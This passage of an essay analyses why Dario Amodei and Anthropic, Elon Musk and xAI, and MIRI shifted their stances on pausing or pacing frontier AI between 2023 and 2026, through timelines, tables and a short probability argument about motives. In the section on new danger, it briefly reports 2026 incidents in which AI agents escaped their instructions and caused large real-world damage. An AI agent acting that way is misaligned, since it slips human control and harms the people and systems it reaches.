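But the benefit of slowing down has risen from zero to 26 percentage points. These numbers are invented, though Amodei described his view to CNN in similar terms the day he published the essay. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as saying that he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, but that it is more illuminating to ask which paths go well. He considers the risk very low on the right path. He also said that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology and make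 the risk very high. In his view, then, the safest speed is somewhere between racing and stopping.

Amodei still wants the United States and its allies to keep a lead over China, as he did in 2024. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake them, and that he supports restrictions on chip exports. His position is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for safety. Since 2024, his views have changed mainly on how much of the lead to give up and when to start.

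It remains unclear what Amodei would want if China could be bound too. In January 2026, he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone joined. The two statements could be consistent if he had a short pause in mind in January. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Readers would learn more about his policy from his answer than from another estimate of the risk.

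### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had changed its own rules in the opposite direction before Amodei's essay appeared. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that, under the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, Anthropic endorsed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

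| Date | Risk | Policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | No company figure | Pause if safeguards fall behind | More dangerous models need stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | No company figure | No promise to pause without a significant lead | Rivals would carry on |
| July–September 2026 | No company figure, but see Amodei's | Endorse the letter, then admit outside evaluators and ask the industry to slow down | Safety work needs time to keep up |
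| November 2026 | No company figure, but see Amodei's | Delay the next model and ask for a binding law | One careless company could endanger everyone |

A company can abandon a promise to stop and then ask the whole industry to slow down without being hypocritical. Anthropic's two decisions are consistent if it believes that restraint works only when rivals share it, as in the high-risk version of the two-state game. Someone whose fear of AI stayed constant could therefore drop a unilateral promise in February and support a joint slowdown in July.

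The November measures also fit this reading. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, except in safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters, which is about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wants for everyone. A company that fears being overtaken might do this, but so might one that wants to look careful without slowing down much.

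Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others. Amodei presents these measures as experiments and says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is therefore holding back more than it did in the spring, but it has not promised to continue.

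Outsiders can check some of this. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to new models since mid-October. thezvi doubts that the access fully matches what Anthropic promised, because the company also has intellectual property to protect. If inspection is this awkward between two friendly organizations in the same country, it would presumably be much harder for inspectors working for a rival power.

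### Musk's pause and Musk's company

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter and, in the same month, incorporated xAI, a company to build advanced AI.

| Date | Risk | Policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No number | Signs the pause letter and incorporates xAI | The letter says nobody can reliably control the new systems |
| July 2023 | No number | Launches xAI publicly | He would pause AI if he could, but thinks it unrealistic |
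| July 2025 | Up to 20% (date of the estimate unclear) | Releases the model Grok 4 | He expects AI to be good, and would like to see it either way |
| September 2026 | About 20%, repeated from earlier | Endorses Amodei's essay | "Dario is right" |

Musk signed the letter and founded xAI in the same month, so it is hard to say that he first wanted restraint and later changed his mind. He may have wanted everyone to stop but expected that they wouldn't, which is how a state reasons in the two-state game. He may also have supported a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4 because it would have held back OpenAI, which xAI had to catch, while barely affecting xAI, which had no model to pause. His conduct in 2023 is consistent with both explanations.

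In July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. His remark suggests that people can also become more willing to build AI without lowering their estimate of the risk, because they have become resigned to the danger or curious about it.

Musk's 2026 endorsement commits him to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that his three words name no policy, and that xAI had raised \$20 billion to expand its computing power and develop AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address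 Amodei's first worry, because AI can improve its successors inside a laboratory without being released.

### MIRI's turn to politics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its history on technical alignment research. Its later campaign for a halt, which produced the draft agreement described earlier, is the largest policy change among these cases.

| Date | Risk | Policy | Reason given |
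|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | High, but no number | Rethink its research | Its main research programme had made too little progress |
| April 2022 | Near-certain failure in Yudkowsky's post, but no number | "Death with dignity" | Humanity wasn't going to solve alignment |
| January 2024 | Extinction expected by default, but no number | Put policy and public communication ahead of research | Alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while governments and the public had become more receptive |

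MIRI's estimate of the risk probably rose between 2020 and 2022, because losing confidence in alignment research is a reason to expect a catastrophe. That pessimism alone led to Yudkowsky's bleak "death with dignity" post rather than a campaign for a treaty. MIRI called for an international halt later, after the public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave it a reason to think that governments might listen. A higher estimate of the risk probably explains little of this change, since someone who already put the risk at 95 percent in 2022 could raise it by at most 5 points.

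MIRI sells no AI products, so a commercial motive is less plausible for it than for Anthropic or xAI. But it depends on donors and public attention, and a plain demand for a halt may attract more of both than mathematical research does. Still, MIRI gave up the work it was known for, and its stated reason matches the one its actions suggest.

### New danger or new hope of agreement

The incidents of 2026 are a good explanation for the timing of Amodei's September essay. Companies had long described agents escaping their instructions as a future problem, but in July it happened and affected a real target. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. He could respond to these incidents without raising his probability of a civilization-wide catastrophe, because a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be reason enough to slow down.

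Anthropic's rewrite in February weakened a commitment to stop, but it came months before the incidents, so they can't explain it. The incidents also haven't led people to agree on one policy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar has responded to the growing alarm by proposing, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei saw the July attack as a warning of catastrophic damage but still rejects a pause. He prefers a rule that blocks new models when their abilities pass certain thresholds without matching progress in safety, though he proposes no values for them.

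Hope of an agreement with China explains less of the change in policy. Later in September, after Amodei had published his essay, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He welcomed the hotline in a November footnote but still supported export controls and called a pause infeasible. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei told CNN that the second and third steps might fail.

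A larger American lead over China may have mattered more to Amodei's change of position than greater trust in China. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that slowing down need not endanger Western dominance, and thezvi thinks the lead is even bigger than Amodei does. If Amodei came to believe during 2026 that the United States was far enough ahead to delay safely, he could support a delay without trusting China any more. But the essay doesn't say that his estimate of the lead has grown, so this is a guess.

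### Self-interest and public pressure

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was also winning the race at the time, with two consecutive profitable quarters. A slowdown benefits the leader if it keeps every company in its current position. Warnings of danger may also advertise a product's power. Earlier that month, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had written publicly about the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read his post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before a share sale that could value the company at \$2 trillion.

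Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection holds whatever Amodei's motives are. (Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough.)

A statement that helps the person making it is weak evidence of a motive. Suppose we start with even odds that Amodei acted mainly from worry or mainly from commercial interest. If a worried executive in his position would publish such an essay 80 percent of the time and a purely commercial one 60 percent of the time, reading it raises the probability of worry from 50 to only

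$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.6} \approx 57\%$$

An action that required a sacrifice would be better evidence. If half of worried executives would take it but only one in ten commercially motivated executives would, the probability that an executive who took it was worried would rise to 83 percent.

After the share sale in November, Amodei asked for stricter laws and delayed a model, which counts against the theory that he wanted publicity only for the sale. But it is hard to say how much these steps cost Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, so investors didn't seem to expect serious harm to the business. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and has described delaying the release of Mythos as a commercial loss, but these are the company's own accounts.

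Amodei's theory of how Anthropic helps the world makes safety and commercial motives even harder to tell apart. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company pushes its rivals to adopt the same precautions. He says this works best when Anthropic leads, and he admits that leading also speeds up the field. A sincere believer in the theory and a cynical shareholder would both want Anthropic in front. They would differ only if safety required a rule that made the company lose its lead, but in his September essay Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

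Public pressure was strong by September. Coxon's post, published on the 9th, three days before Amodei's essay, reached a huge audience and may have affected when Amodei published and how forcefully he wrote. But it came too late to have caused Amodei to ask for binding rules in June or Anthropic to endorse the letter in July. Pressure from inside the company could have started earlier, since Coxon says his colleagues were already afraid, but nobody outside the company can tell when.

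Politicians may put more pressure on the companies in 2027. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of a law on AI development, though Trump could veto it. Casar and Sanders want such a law to ban superintelligence, while Amodei wants it to set how fast companies approach it.
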